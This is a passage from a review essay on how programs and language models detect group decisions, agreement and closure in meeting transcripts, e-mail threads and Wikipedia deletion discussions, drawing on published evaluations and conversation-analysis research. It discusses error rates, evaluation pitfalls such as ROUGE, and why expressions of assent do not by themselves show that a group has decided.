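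A program also has to work out which utterances belong to which decision. Groups often discuss several decisions at once. In one AMI meeting, remarks about a spinning wheel, a curved case, rubber buttons and vegetable colours are mixed together. In *Summarizing Decisions in Spoken Meetings* (2011), Lu Wang and Claire Cardie grouped the decision-related utterances of 129 AMI meetings by decision and then summarised each group. Their program started from utterances that people had already identified as decision-related.

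The best grouping method was a classifier that predicted whether two utterances supported the same decision, using evidence such as shared words and the time between them. It scored 0.75 on B-cubed F1, which measures how well each utterance's group matches its true group. Dividing the utterances into topics in order of time scored 0.59, and putting them all in one group scored 0.44.

Wang and Cardie scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the words they share with a summary written by a person. The best F1 was 0.44 with the correct groups and 0.23 with automatic groups, hardly better than the 0.21 that one method reached with no grouping. Correct grouping therefore helped a lot, but automatic grouping was not accurate enough to bring much of the benefit.

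One automatically formed group mixed two decisions, to use personal face plates and to make the case of plastic coated in rubber. From this group, one method produced "actual remote plastic casings rubber", which omits the face plates. The output also has no verb or hedge, so a reader could not tell whether the participants had chosen these materials or only mentioned them.

Meeting Decision Tracker, a system by Inoue and colleagues for Japanese business meetings, detects decision utterances and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. Annotators prepared 1,120 examples by restoring omitted information from earlier turns, removing fillers and changing spoken language into written language. A language model based on T5, a general text-to-text model, learned from these examples to pick out important words in the earlier turns and write the new sentence.

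Three people compared the rewritten utterances with the originals. They judged that 68.5% kept the meaning and added useful information, 20.7% kept the meaning without adding anything, and 10.8% lost some or all of the meaning. All three had helped build the dataset, so outside readers might have been stricter. In a separate test of how closely the rewrites matched the meaning of human versions, they averaged 1.90 on a scale where 2 was "acceptable".

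In one example, given in English, the speaker wonders whether the team can trust a number and then says "we'll check on the number of containers to be replaced". The rewritten version helpfully adds that the prerequisites are for the Sapporo site, but it omits the speaker's doubt and replaces "we'll check" with "should be confirmed". Some of this may be due to translation from Japanese, but a manager reading the list would not know who was supposed to check.

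Only about half of the detector's flags were correct, and the rewriter would also turn the false ones into neat written sentences. The human ratings don't cover this problem, because the test used only utterances that annotators had labelled as decisions. The rewriter also receives only earlier turns, so if the team changed its mind ten minutes later, the rewritten decision would stay the same.

### Minutes written by language models

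A large language model can read a whole transcript and write the minutes in one step, without separate programs for detecting, grouping and rewriting. *Aleena* (2026), which describes an assistant for teams that write research software, includes a typical prompt. The prompt lists the required outputs (a summary, decisions, action items, risks and open questions) and includes an instruction not to invent facts.

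The separate list of open questions is useful because it gives the model a place for matters the group has not settled. But each decision or action item is a single piece of text, with no separate field for its owner, its status or the words that support it. The sample action item, about confirming which repository to use, has no owner. A developer could easily require these fields, though a model might then fill in an owner when nobody had accepted the task.

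In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) measured how often current systems name the right owner. They work for Otter.ai, a company that sells meeting notes. For their artificial meetings, a language model invented organisations, projects and conversations, and speech software turned the conversations into audio. Their main test used 238 meetings to compare a system built from OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.5, with one built from Google's Gemini models.

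| Information available | Correct owner, OpenAI system | Correct owner, Gemini system |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of this meeting only | 48.5% | 6.9% |
| Also the system's own notes on earlier meetings | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| Also voice samples, names, slides and e-mails | 69.0% | 63.0% |

Porada and colleagues gave the OpenAI system partial credit for partly matching names but required an exact match from the Gemini system, so the table does not show that the OpenAI system is better.

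The improvement in the last row comes largely from matching voices to names. With audio alone, a system may identify which voice accepted a task but not the person's name. In one case, the OpenAI system wrote "Bevan" from the audio, "Devin" with the earlier notes, and the correct "Devon Ashby" only with the other material. Even then, about a third of the owners were wrong. Real meetings could be harder or easier, and Porada and colleagues don't claim that their figures would apply to natural recordings.

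A wrong name is fairly easy to notice, since the person concerned will probably object. A decision that the group never made may be harder to spot. The best recent evidence on this comes from models' answers to questions about meetings rather than from minutes. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 20 transcripts from AMI, ICSI and parliamentary meetings. One program generated natural questions and learned to ask more of the kinds that led to mistakes. Another scored each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, and a score of 3 or less on either counted as a failure.

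The failure rate was 5.2% for GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1% for GPT-4.1 and 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. Khairy and colleagues then had a language model sort the 1,049 failures into eight types. Multiplying each model's failure rate by the share of each type gives these approximate numbers of failures per 1,000 questions:

| Type of failure | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording turned into a confident claim | 15 | 25 | 43 |
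| Wrong speaker | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| Tentative or unresolved outcome reported as decided | 4 | 18 | 19 |
| Invented or over-specified action item | 8 | 8 | 15 |

The most common type of error includes cases like "let's do that", where a speaker uses a word such as "this" or "that" and the model picks one interpretation even though the transcript allows several.

GPT-5.2-chat and GPT-4.1 produce about the same number of invented action items per question. These items make up 15.8% of GPT-5.2-chat's failures but only 8.3% of GPT-4.1's, because GPT-5.2-chat, the better model, made fewer errors of other kinds. This comparison is rough, because the program searched for difficult questions separately for each model.

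None of these numbers is an error rate for minutes. They are too high because the search looked for difficult questions. In a test on five transcripts, it found failures in 7.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% when it chose the kinds of question at random. But many of the questions, such as who spoke first, were not about decisions, so their answers could not overstate one. The rate among questions about decisions could therefore be well above 4 in 1,000.

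The scoring program is also imperfect. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated 90 test answers in three independent assessments, and Khairy and colleagues audited the ratings. Judged by those ratings, 85% of the failures the program flagged were real, and it found 81% of all failures. In another test, they planted 239 errors in correct answers, and the program caught 91.6%. The errors were of five kinds, such as swapped speakers and changed numbers, but none specifically turned a suggestion into a decision. How reliably the program detects this mistake is still unknown.

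### Why a good score can hide a false decision

ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, is especially bad at detecting false decisions. ROUGE-1 compares single words:

- precision = shared words / words in the automatic summary
- recall = shared words / words in the human summary

Suppose Maya had never said "let's do that" and the team had left lunch open. A person writes, "Priya suggested ordering the hot lunch from the hotel." One program writes, "They approved ordering the hot lunch from the hotel." Another writes, "Priya proposed a hotel meal, with nothing settled yet." All three sentences have nine words. The first program's sentence shares seven of them with the person's, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.78. The second program's sentence is the accurate one, but it shares only "Priya" and "hotel" and scores 0.22.

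The gap is wider with ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words. The false summary shares six of eight pairs and scores 0.75, while the accurate one shares none and scores zero. Both measures give "suggested" and "approved" the same weight as any other word, even though that word may be the only difference between a sentence about a proposal and one about a decision.

A language model used as a judge can recognise that "proposed" and "suggested" mean nearly the same thing, but its instructions must also tell it which errors to look for. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) describes a competition that scored automatically generated minutes mainly with GPT-4, and also with ROUGE. The four criteria were whether the minutes covered the major topics, read fluently, were grammatical and kept to important content. Minutes could do well on all four even if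 they reported every proposal as a decision.

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which people counted the invented decisions, proposals recorded as decisions, and missed reversals in minutes written by language models. Such a study may exist, but the evidence above is not a substitute for one. Khairy and colleagues' eight types do not include a separate one for decisions that the group later reversed.

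In a useful test, people would first list what each meeting decided, left open, rejected and reversed, then check every item the model had listed as a decision. The artificial meetings in *OSynth* could support a version that takes less work, because the program that generates them records each organisation's decisions.

The test should report both the share of undecided proposals that the model lists as decisions and the share of listed decisions that are false, because the two can differ greatly. AMI annotators found about four decisions per meeting. Suppose a group also discusses 20 proposals without adopting them, and the model lists all four real decisions but also 10% of the unadopted proposals. Two of the six listed decisions, or a third, are then false.

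## Agreement and outcomes in written threads

Groups also make decisions by e-mail, in chat channels and on discussion pages. Unlike spoken meetings, these threads need no speech recognition, and every message carries its author's name. The harder problems are working out which message a reply answers and whether the group has settled anything.

### What changes in writing

An e-mail has no tone of voice, so a reluctant "yes, let's do that" looks the same as an eager one. Replies are also much slower than in a meeting and can arrive days later, after the proposal has changed. A meeting has a known set of people in the room, but a mailing list's archive doesn't show which silent members read everything and which haven't opened the list for months.

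A reaction such as a thumbs-up belongs to one message, so its target is clear. But it can mean "I agree", "thanks" or "I've seen this", and the last of these is only a backchannel.

It can also be unclear which message a typed reply answers. Suppose Maya e-mails the team, "The trainer can't do the fourteenth. Shall we move to the twenty-first?" Tom replies, "If we move it, let's cut it to half a day." Priya, who hasn't seen Tom's reply, answers Maya with "+1", a common shorthand for support. Her message arrives just after Tom's, so a program that links each reply to the message before it would record her as supporting a half-day course, when she has only agreed to the new date.

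The reply link stored in the e-mail would prevent this mistake, because it points to Maya's message. But people often reply from the newest message in a thread, whichever message they are answering. If Priya had done that, then pasted in Maya's question and typed "+1" below it, the link would point to Tom's message, and the quotation from Maya would be the better guide. In chat programs that allow editing, Maya could also change "twenty-first" to "twenty-eighth" after Priya had approved it.

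Quotations are common enough to be useful. Abbott, Walker and colleagues (2011), in *How can you say such things?!?*, collected 109,553 posts from the debate site 4forums.com, and 55% of them quoted something. They had people label about 10,000 quotations with responses but discarded 18% of these, mostly because they could not trace the quotation to an earlier post. They also cite a program that identified the message a post was answering with 70% accuracy. Jamison and Gurevych (2014), in *Adjacency Pair Recognition in Wikipedia Discussions using Lexical Pairs*, treat recovering such links as a research task in its own right.

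Quoted text can also mislead a program. A proposal that five people quote appears six times in the thread, and a program could credit it to someone who quoted it in order to object. Karan, Khare and colleagues (2023), in *LEDA*, studied e-mails from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary organisation that writes technical standards for the internet. Before labelling anything, they separated the text each author had written from quotations and signatures.

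### Does a reply agree with the message it answers?

Most research on written agreement uses sites where people argue for the sake of arguing. Abbott and colleagues took posts about subjects such as evolution, gun control and abortion, and paired each quotation in them with the text directly below it. Five to seven online workers rated each pair from −5 (disagreement) to 5 (agreement).

Workers read 73% of responses beginning with "yes" as agreement, which makes the word a fairly weak clue. They read 67% of responses beginning with "really" and 66% of those beginning with "no" as disagreement, compared with about 50% of responses with no such opening.

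Abbott and colleagues' best classifier was right about 68% of the time, compared with 63% for one that used only single words. They tested both on 682 pairs, half agreements and half disagreements, after removing neutral pairs. Threads on that site are less balanced, with almost three disagreements for every agreement in a later sample. At that ratio, if the classifier were right 68% of the time about each class, only about 42% of the responses it labeled as agreements would be agreements, even with neutral responses left out.

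Rosenthal and McKeown (2015), in *I Couldn't Agree More*, kept the neutral posts and compared three sources. The largest was Create Debate, a site where people declare a side, for or against, each time they post. They counted a reply as agreement if it was on the same side as the post above it, which gave them 185,479 labelled posts without using annotators. The other two sources were a sample from 4forums and 50 Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. The talk pages come from the collection described in *Annotating Agreement and Disagreement in Threaded Discussion* (2012), for which annotators labelled whole threads instead of isolated pairs.

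*DEBAGREEMENT* (Pougué-Biyong, Semenova and colleagues, 2021) used 42,894 comment-reply pairs from five political forums on Reddit. The table compares class balance in these sources and in the IETF e-mails, where the units are passages within messages.

| Source | Items | Agree | Disagree | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create Debate | 185,479 posts | 21% | 33% | 47% |
| 4forums | 5,940 posts | 7% | 21% | 72% |
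| Wikipedia talk pages | 822 posts | 5% | 18% | 77% |
| Reddit political forums | 42,894 replies | 34% | 40% | 26% |
| IETF e-mails | 8,230 passages | 8% | 4% | about 88% |

Disagreement is more common than agreement in every source except the IETF e-mails, where agreements outnumber disagreements by nearly two to one. People come to a debate site to argue and can leave at any time, whereas an IETF working group has to produce a standard. In *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025) similarly distinguish spontaneous talk on Reddit from discussion among open-source software developers, which has goals such as consensus and formal rules for reaching them. A program trained on debates will therefore be biased towards finding disagreement in work threads.

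Rosenthal and McKeown's results show that the source matters a lot. Their classifier used the words in both posts, the reply's position in the thread, and signs that the second writer was copying the first writer's style.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1, agree | F1, disagree | F1, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create Debate | Create Debate | 0.59 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 4forums | 4forums | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
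| Create Debate | 4forums | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Create Debate | Wikipedia talk pages | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 4forums | Wikipedia talk pages | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

The perfect score in the first row comes from how the posts were labelled. Rosenthal and McKeown labelled a Create Debate post "neither" if it opened the debate, directly answered the opening question, or continued the same author's previous post. The classifier could recover this rule because its features included the post's depth in the thread and whether the same author had written the post above. The perfect score raises the average F1 for Create Debate to 0.78, but the agreement and disagreement scores are more informative.

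The other labels on Create Debate can also be wrong, because two people on the same side can still disagree with each other's arguments. Rosenthal and McKeown examined mistakes on posts labelled as agreement and found that the label itself was wrong in 73% of cases. Even so, training on the large, noisy Create Debate collection gave better results on Wikipedia than training on the smaller hand-labelled one.

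Thread position helped on the two debate sites but was unreliable on Wikipedia, where editors don't have to place a reply under the message it answers. A classifier trained on Create Debate using only thread position had an average F1 of 0.37 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.39 for one using only the reply. Thread position is probably also unreliable in work chats where people ignore the "reply" button.

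The Reddit data allows a better test of whether detectors work on topics they weren't trained on. BERT, the language model Inoue and colleagues used on business meetings, was about as accurate on the Brexit forum when trained on the other four forums (62.2%) as when trained on Brexit itself (62.4%). On the Black Lives Matter forum, which had the fewest examples, training on the other forums raised accuracy from 58.3% to 70.8%. These results are encouraging, given the topic bias that Karan and colleagues found in detectors trained on meetings about remote controls.

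Accuracy fell much further when the style of writing changed. Pougué-Biyong and colleagues also used Perspectrum, a collection of formally worded claims and arguments, and removed neutral replies from the Reddit data to match it. BERT trained on Perspectrum was 90.5% accurate on Perspectrum but only 54% to 58% accurate on the Reddit forums. On two of those forums, always choosing the more common class would have been more accurate. A model trained on Reddit did almost as badly on Perspectrum. *GraphNLI*, which uses the surrounding thread to classify replies, reports 83% accuracy on the debating platform Kialo, but that figure doesn't show how accurate it would be on office e-mail.

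With neutral replies included, the language models that Pougué-Biyong and colleagues tested labelled about 62% to 64% of replies correctly. On the Brexit test set, BERT labelled about 576 replies as agreements. Of these, about 347 were agreements, 145 were neutral and 84 were disagreements. Many of the neutral replies accepted part of a comment and disputed the rest, as people often do when responding to proposals at work.

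Two choices in building this dataset probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. Pougué-Biyong and colleagues dropped about 13% of the pairs because annotators were unsure or disagreed too much, and these would have been among the hardest. They also removed comments of fewer than ten words, so the scores don't measure performance on short replies such as "+1", "agreed" and "fine by me", which often settle questions in work threads.

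BERT also made little use of the message that a reply was answering. On the Brexit forum, it reached 60.7% accuracy from the reply alone and 62.4% from both messages. It had mostly learned the typical wording of agreeing and disagreeing replies. That may be enough to measure how hostile a forum is, but a record of decisions also has to show what Priya's "+1" supports.

Agreement was easier to detect in the IETF e-mails. A model that combined BERT with a second network for processing passages in sequence had a precision of 67% and a recall of 72%, for an F1 of 0.69. Human annotators, scored against each other in the same way, averaged 0.74. The agreement label is broad, though. Karan and colleagues began with the ISO 24617-2 scheme, which Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues used in *A Large-Scale Corpus of E-mail Conversations* to label 35,000 sentences from more than 2,000 e-mail threads. Annotators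 of the IETF e-mails kept confusing the scheme's finer categories, so Karan's team merged several. One merged category covers both agreeing with an opinion and accepting a task, so "good point" and "I'll do it" get the same label.

Comparable scores for language models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. *Finding Common Ground* tested them on standard collections of social-media posts but cautions that short, opinionated posts are a poor match for structured debate. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) has a more useful design, although its participants are language models. Each participant labels its own reply on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A different model then rates the reply on the same scale without seeing that label, which gives a kappa for the two ratings. If people labelled their own replies this way, researchers could measure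 how often a reader mistakes the writer's position. Labels added later by outsiders cannot show this, because they only record how other readers interpreted the reply.

### Predicting how a thread will end

Wikipedia's deletion discussions are unusually useful for studying outcomes because each is about a single question and ends with a recorded result. An editor nominates an article for deletion, and others discuss it for about a week, often putting "keep" or "delete" in bold. An administrator then closes the discussion with a decision, which usually follows the group's view. If the editors do not reach a consensus, the administrator records that and the article stays.

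Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *WiDe-analysis*, collected 18,528 of these discussions from January 2023 to July 2024 and trained several language models to predict the outcome from the text. The best, RoBERTa-Large, was right 79% of the time, compared with 54% for always answering "delete". Its results on the 3,709 test discussions varied greatly by outcome:

| Outcome | Discussions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
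|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 2,010 | 89% | 92% | 0.90 |
| Redirect to another article | 471 | 79% | 77% | 0.78 |
| Merge with another article | 211 | 74% | 72% | 0.73 |
| Keep | 605 | 70% | 74% | 0.72 |
| Speedy keep | 88 | 47% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Nomination withdrawn | 36 | 60% | 32% | 0.42 |
| No consensus | 239 | 37% | 31% | 0.34 |
| Speedy delete | 49 | 39% | 25% | 0.31 |

The low score for "speedy delete" matters little to most readers, because the article is deleted either way. The score for "no consensus" is more worrying. The model correctly labelled about 74 of the 239 discussions in which the editors had failed to agree, and wrongly gave the same label to about 126 others. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2025), in *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!*, report that its labels for the 239 discussions were split almost evenly between "no consensus", "delete" and "keep". Roughly two-thirds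 of these labels therefore indicated a decision that the editors had not reached. A "keep" label would be right about what happened to the article, but wrong about whether the editors had agreed.

The model did not depend heavily on the bold votes. When Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke hid them, accuracy fell only from 79% to 73%, since the comments usually make the writer's position clear. F1 fell most for "keep", from 0.72 to 0.51. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given a few examples but no special training, reached 77% accuracy, close to the best model. But its average F1 across the eight outcomes was 0.45, compared with 0.58 for the best model, so it did worse on the rarer outcomes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may have narrowed this gap.

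Classifying one comment is easier than predicting the outcome of a whole discussion. The best model classified single comments into four possible positions with 94% accuracy and an average F1 of 0.83. (The 2025 paper describes this average as weighted by class size, but that cannot be right, because recall averaged that way always equals accuracy, and the reported recall is only 81%.) A program could classify nearly every comment correctly and still have trouble predicting the outcome, because it must also estimate how an administrator will weigh the arguments and whether a divided discussion leans far enough to one side.

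Moving a model to another site caused problems here too. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke trained a model on Wikipedia for a simpler test, with only "keep" and "delete" as answers, and tried it on related sites run by volunteers. Its F1 was 0.76 on Wikipedia, 0.61 and 0.43 on two parts of the database Wikidata, 0.44 on Wikinews and 0.07 on Wikiquote, a collection of quotations. They attribute the Wikiquote result to the distinctive nature of its discussions. But if 0.07 is an average over the two answers, the model was wrong more than nine times in ten, and reversing its answers would make most of them right. A mix-up between the two labels would explain that better than a difference in style.

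Annotators marked passages in the IETF e-mails where someone explicitly stated a decision, but the threads have no outcome labels. The annotators found 359 such passages, compared with 2,225 that proposed an action. Karan and colleagues suggest that participants may prefer discussing options to explicitly choosing one.

Their model found only 28% of the stated decisions, and 39% of the passages it flagged were correct. These figures give an F1 of 0.33, not the 0.47 printed in the paper. Human annotators averaged 0.63. Further training on the whole IETF archive lowered the F1 for agreement from 0.69 to 0.55, possibly because the model lost some of its general knowledge of language.

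Even a perfect detector of these passages would not produce a list of settled questions. The annotation guide's example of a stated decision is "We will incorporate this." As one would expect, the people writing a draft standard stated the most decisions. With such a sentence, they tell the group what the next version will contain, but other members can still object to that version.

### Who closes the discussion

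In a Wikipedia deletion discussion, editors comment and an administrator judges their comments and closes the discussion as a separate step. The discussion stays open even if twenty editors write "delete" on the first day, and the administrator can close it as "no consensus" if the editors never agree. After it closes, someone can nominate the same article again, for example if the original nominator withdrew the nomination.

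The chairs of IETF working groups judge whether their group has reached "rough consensus". RFC 7282, an IETF memo on the practice, explains that this judgement depends on whether the group has addressed the objections, not on how many people support the proposal. To address an objection, the group must consider it seriously and answer it, but need not make the change the objector wants.

Suppose twelve people in a working group answer a proposal with "+1", and a thirteenth warns that it will break older equipment. In one version of the thread, several members test the equipment, find that the proposal affects only a model nobody uses any more, and explain why they accept breaking it. In the other, nobody replies to the warning. The count is twelve to one in both threads, and the question stays open in both until the chair declares rough consensus, but the chair would have good grounds to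 do so only in the first.

To help the chair, a program would have to find each objection, link it to the replies and judge whether they answered it. Current results are weakest on the first step. On the IETF e-mails, the model detected agreement well, with an F1 of 0.69, but its F1 for disagreement was 0.17. It found 24% of the disagreements, and 14% of the passages it flagged were disagreements. Annotators reached an F1 of 0.68 for disagreement, so people can recognise these objections reasonably well. The missed disagreements matter because the IETF's rule allows an objection to decide the outcome regardless of the number of supporters.

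### A likely outcome is not a closed thread

A program can be very good at predicting what the group or its closer will eventually decide, but useless for detecting whether they have already decided and the thread is closed.

Early votes strongly predict the result of deletion discussions, according to research by Mayfield and Black that Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke summarise. Suppose that when a nomination gets five early votes to delete and none to keep, the article is deleted after a week in 90% of cases. A program that forecasts deletion for all such nominations on the second day will be right 90% of the time, but if it lists them as decided that day, it will be wrong every time, because the discussions are still open. An editor might find new sources on the fifth day and save one of the articles.

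The Wikipedia models could not distinguish open discussions from closed ones, because Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke trained them only on finished discussions and "still open" was not among the eight labels. Their software nevertheless accepts the URL of an open discussion. Its output, such as "speedy delete" with a probability of 0.99 in the sample, does not show whether anyone has closed the discussion.

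The text of a finished discussion may also contain clues that a forecaster would not have. One Wikidata example in the 2025 paper includes the word "Deleted" in the discussion. If that is the closer's verdict, a model trained on such text can pick up the outcome without predicting it. A fair test would cut each discussion off after one, three and five days. At each point, the model would predict the outcome, to test forecasting, and classify the thread as open or closed, to test closure detection.

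Activity in a thread is a poor substitute for this information. About two-thirds of questions in the IETF e-mails never received an answer, so a thread can go quiet while a question is still open. Discussion can also continue after an outcome is announced. On a Reddit forum where people judge everyday moral dilemmas, the site announces the majority's verdict after a time, but Goglia and colleagues found in more than 6,000 threads that people kept talking. They gave fewer verdicts than before, tended to disagree with the majority's, and used more persuasive language.

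When a group has someone designated to declare its decisions, a simple rule may identify them more reliably than a language model. On Wikipedia, a program can look for the administrator's closing decision. On an IETF mailing list, it can check whether a statement of consensus came from the working group's chair, since the IETF publishes data on who holds which role. This check would also keep the program from treating a draft author's "We will incorporate this" as the group's final decision. A team's chat channel usually has no record of whose approval is final, so a program could not apply the rule there.

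## What an expression of agreement shows about group closure

It is tempting to reason that if people said yes, the group has decided. Someone who files every "yeah" after a proposal as a decision relies on this inference. It holds only if six things are true:

1. The "yes" endorsed something and was more than a sign of listening.
2. It endorsed the proposal in question, and the speaker knew what that proposal was.
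3. Everyone whose assent the group needs gave it.
4. The speakers committed themselves to acting on the proposal, beyond saying that they liked it.
5. The answer was final rather than provisional.
6. The people who gave it had the authority to settle the question.

Assuming that all six of these conditions hold can be unsafe even when each is fairly safe to assume alone. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only 53% of the time. The 90% is invented, and in practice the conditions are probably related.

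### Listening, endorsing and the ease of saying yes

The closest studies of words like "yeah" come from conversation analysis, in which researchers examine recordings in fine detail, including the length of pauses, to work out how people respond to one another. Schegloff (1982), in *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement*, examined backchannels such as "uh huh", which he called continuers. *Between and Within Alternative Sequential Treatments of Continuers and Assessments* (1986) summarises his account. By saying "uh huh", a listener shows that they understand the speaker is partway through a longer turn, and passes up the chance both to say something longer and to query what they have just heard.

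Schegloff's *Third turn repair* describes continuers as "quasi-turns", which are less than full turns, though people can notice when one is missing. A continuer is therefore some evidence that the listener is following, since they could have asked a question instead, but it is very weak evidence of support. Suppose Maya says, "If we start at nine," Tom says "Uh huh," and Maya goes on, "half of us will miss the early train." A program that counted Tom's "uh huh" as agreement would record him as supporting a nine o'clock start, which Maya was arguing against.

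Other short responses, such as "oh wow", react to what was said. Listeners use a continuer to show that they expect the speaker to go on, whereas an assessment such as "that's great" can end a topic. Timing therefore helps to distinguish endorsement from listening. A "yeah" just after a complete proposal is more likely to be an endorsement than one in the middle of it.

Even a real endorsement can be weaker evidence than it appears, because saying yes is easier than saying no. Conversation analysts call agreement the "preferred" response, a term that describes how people usually deliver a response, not what they privately want. Anita Pomerantz described this pattern in responses to assessments in 1984. Stevanovic (2012), in *Establishing joint decisions in a dyad*, reports that Houtkoop later found something similar for proposals, which people tend to accept immediately but often delay rejecting.

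Someone with doubts may pause or begin with "yeah, but". A program that looked only at the first word would count the objection as agreement, and a transcript without timings would not show the pause.

### Which proposal, and whose assent

A sincere "yeah" right after a proposal with several parts may accept only some of them. For example, when Maya says, "Let's take the bigger room and start at nine," Priya may say "Yeah" while thinking only about the room, then be surprised by the start time when the invitation arrives.

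People can also say yes to something they don't yet know enough about. Stevanovic analysed about ten hours of video from 15 planning meetings in seven congregations of the Evangelical Lutheran Church in Finland. Most were between one pastor and one cantor, the church's musician. In one meeting, the cantor suggests opening a service with two verses of a choir song instead of an organ prelude. The pastor says "yea" twice, the second time with an emphasis that suggests she has judged the idea for herself. She checks where the song would go and writes down its title.

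A program with access to her notes would have good reason to record a decision here. But the cantor asks whether she knows what the song is, and they settle the matter only after he explains its origins at length. He apparently does not want to rely on her "yea" until she knows what she is accepting.

A group may be unclear about what it is deciding. Stevanovic (2021), in *Three multimodal action packages in responses to proposals during joint decision making*, observes that people constantly negotiate whether they are deciding, when, and about what exactly, as well as the content of the decision. Two colleagues could both say yes to "the new schedule" when one thinks they are adopting it and the other thinks they are choosing a draft to improve.

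Whether an expression of agreement settles a decision also depends on who has to agree. Harvard Law School's *Knowing and Navigating Decision Rules* describes groups in which a chair decides alone and groups in which a board decides. A board may use a majority or a consensus rule. Suppose that three of a board's five members agree to sell a van, and an adviser who is sitting in says "definitely". The three are enough under a majority rule but not under a unanimity rule, and the adviser's agreement doesn't count under either. A program would need the membership list and the rule, and people rarely state either in a meeting.

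### Praise without commitment

The clearest account of how a proposal becomes a decision is Stevanovic's analysis of 297 sequences that began with one. Most of these proposals concerned hymns and choir songs for a later service. When someone says "let's start eating", the others can accept by eating, but nobody can accept a hymn for next Sunday by singing it on the spot. They have to show their acceptance in some other way, and Stevanovic identifies three components:

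- access: the person responding shows that they know what the proposal is about
- agreement: they evaluate the proposal positively (a narrower sense than "endorses")
- commitment: they show that they will act on it

Each component presupposes the one before it. When all three are present, the result is a joint decision. If the sequence stops early, there is no decision. If the person responding to the proposal goes along with the plan but skips access or agreement, Stevanovic calls the result a unilateral decision, because it belongs mainly to the proposer.

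In one quick joint decision, a pastor suggests hymn 33, and the cantor finds the page, answers that she was looking at exactly the same one, and adds "yea". In Stevanovic's analysis, they choose the hymn only when the cantor then says "let's take it", after which they both write it down.

In another meeting, the pastor and cantor speak favourably of a hymn but never choose it. They need an opening hymn for a service in Germany, and the cantor remarks that a certain hymn is fine. The pastor asks how the melody goes. After hearing it, he says that it is "pretty well-known yea" and that people haven't sung it too often, which are two of the usual reasons for choosing a hymn in these meetings. The cantor adds that the composer was Finnish. The pastor then turns to how recently the hymn entered the hymnal, and the cantor changes the subject. An agreement detector would find a "yea" and two favourable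 remarks right after a proposal, with no objection.

People also commit to a proposal without saying they favour it. In one case, a cantor suggests dropping the closing hymn to keep the service from running too long. The pastor looks at the list for 2.7 seconds and says "yea". After the cantor explains the idea further, she says "then let's leave the closing hymn out" and deletes it. She never says that the idea is good, although the cantor returns to it several times and gives her opportunities to say so. Anyone planning the service needs to know only that the hymn is out, but a record that both of them favoured the change would go beyond what the pastor said.

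Stevanovic does not report how many of the 297 sequences ended in each way, so her study shows that people can assent without committing, but not how often they do. Meetings between two people may also differ from larger ones. In a pair, the proposer can see whether the only other person has committed. In a group of eight, one person's "let's do it" may make it easy to miss that the other seven have not committed.

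The three components still suggest what a program should look for. "Good idea" and "yeah, nice" are evidence of a favourable opinion, while "let's take it" and "I'll book it" are evidence of commitment. The written notes, which an audio recording doesn't capture, are useful too, since the pastors and cantors usually wrote a decision down as soon as they made it and rarely reviewed their decisions at the end.

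### Provisional answers and missing authority

People can commit to a plan they expect to change. Suppose Priya says, "Yes, let's say the twenty-first for now, and I'll check the trains." She has accepted the date and taken on a task, but the date depends on what she finds.

Sometimes the proposal itself is provisional. Stevanovic quotes an example from Marjan Huisman's research in which someone at a school management meeting raises "whether we may consider to purchase a little copy machine". A "yes" could approve the purchase or only the idea of considering it, and the words alone don't settle which. Someone who knew how this school handled spending could probably tell.

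Huisman (2001), in *Decision-Making in Meetings as Talk-in-Interaction*, studied four Dutch organisations and concluded that what counts as a decision depends on the communicative situation. If the same sentence can be a decision in one organisation and a passing remark in another, a general-purpose detector cannot learn to distinguish the two just from more examples of the sentence. It would need examples from the organisation in question, labelled by people who know its customs.

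People may also agree on a question they don't have the authority to decide. If Lena has to approve every deposit for the training day, even firm agreement among the others does not fix the date.

Some groups hold debates that settle nothing. In Novak's interview *Comment s'arrêtent les décisions collectives*, the scholar Philippe Urfalino describes research on discussions inside a new French political party. Members debated each subject for a fixed time, then stopped without a vote or a proposal that would stand if nobody contested it. Afterwards, people who thought their idea had attracted enough interest tried to carry it out, for example by organising a demonstration.

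Assent was useful in those debates because it showed members whom they could count on for help, but it did not produce a collective decision. Urfalino describes a collective decision as one that ends discussion and binds the group: it authorises an action in the group's name and obliges members to regard that action as the group's own. A detector that found a popular proposal in such a debate might correctly predict a demonstration, but it would be wrong to report that the party had decided to hold one.

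### When silence settles the question

Inferring closure from assent can also miss decisions, because some groups close a question when hardly anyone has said yes. Urfalino calls the rule they follow "apparent consensus" or non-opposition. After a discussion, someone, usually a person with some authority, proposes what seems to be its outcome. A few people approve, most stay silent, and the proposal becomes the decision because nobody has contested it. Even a single mild objection defeats the proposal, and the group has to resume its discussion. If every proposal meets an objection, the group makes no decision.

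Urfalino's *The Rule of Non-Opposition* contrasts this logic of consent, in which members only have to let a proposal pass, with the logic of approval, in which voters state which option they support. In the interview, Urfalino says that silent members may approve and see no need to say so, have reservations, be unsure, prefer to leave the matter to others, or oppose the proposal but lack an argument they think the group would accept. The question is closed in all of these cases, although nobody knows how many members favour the outcome.

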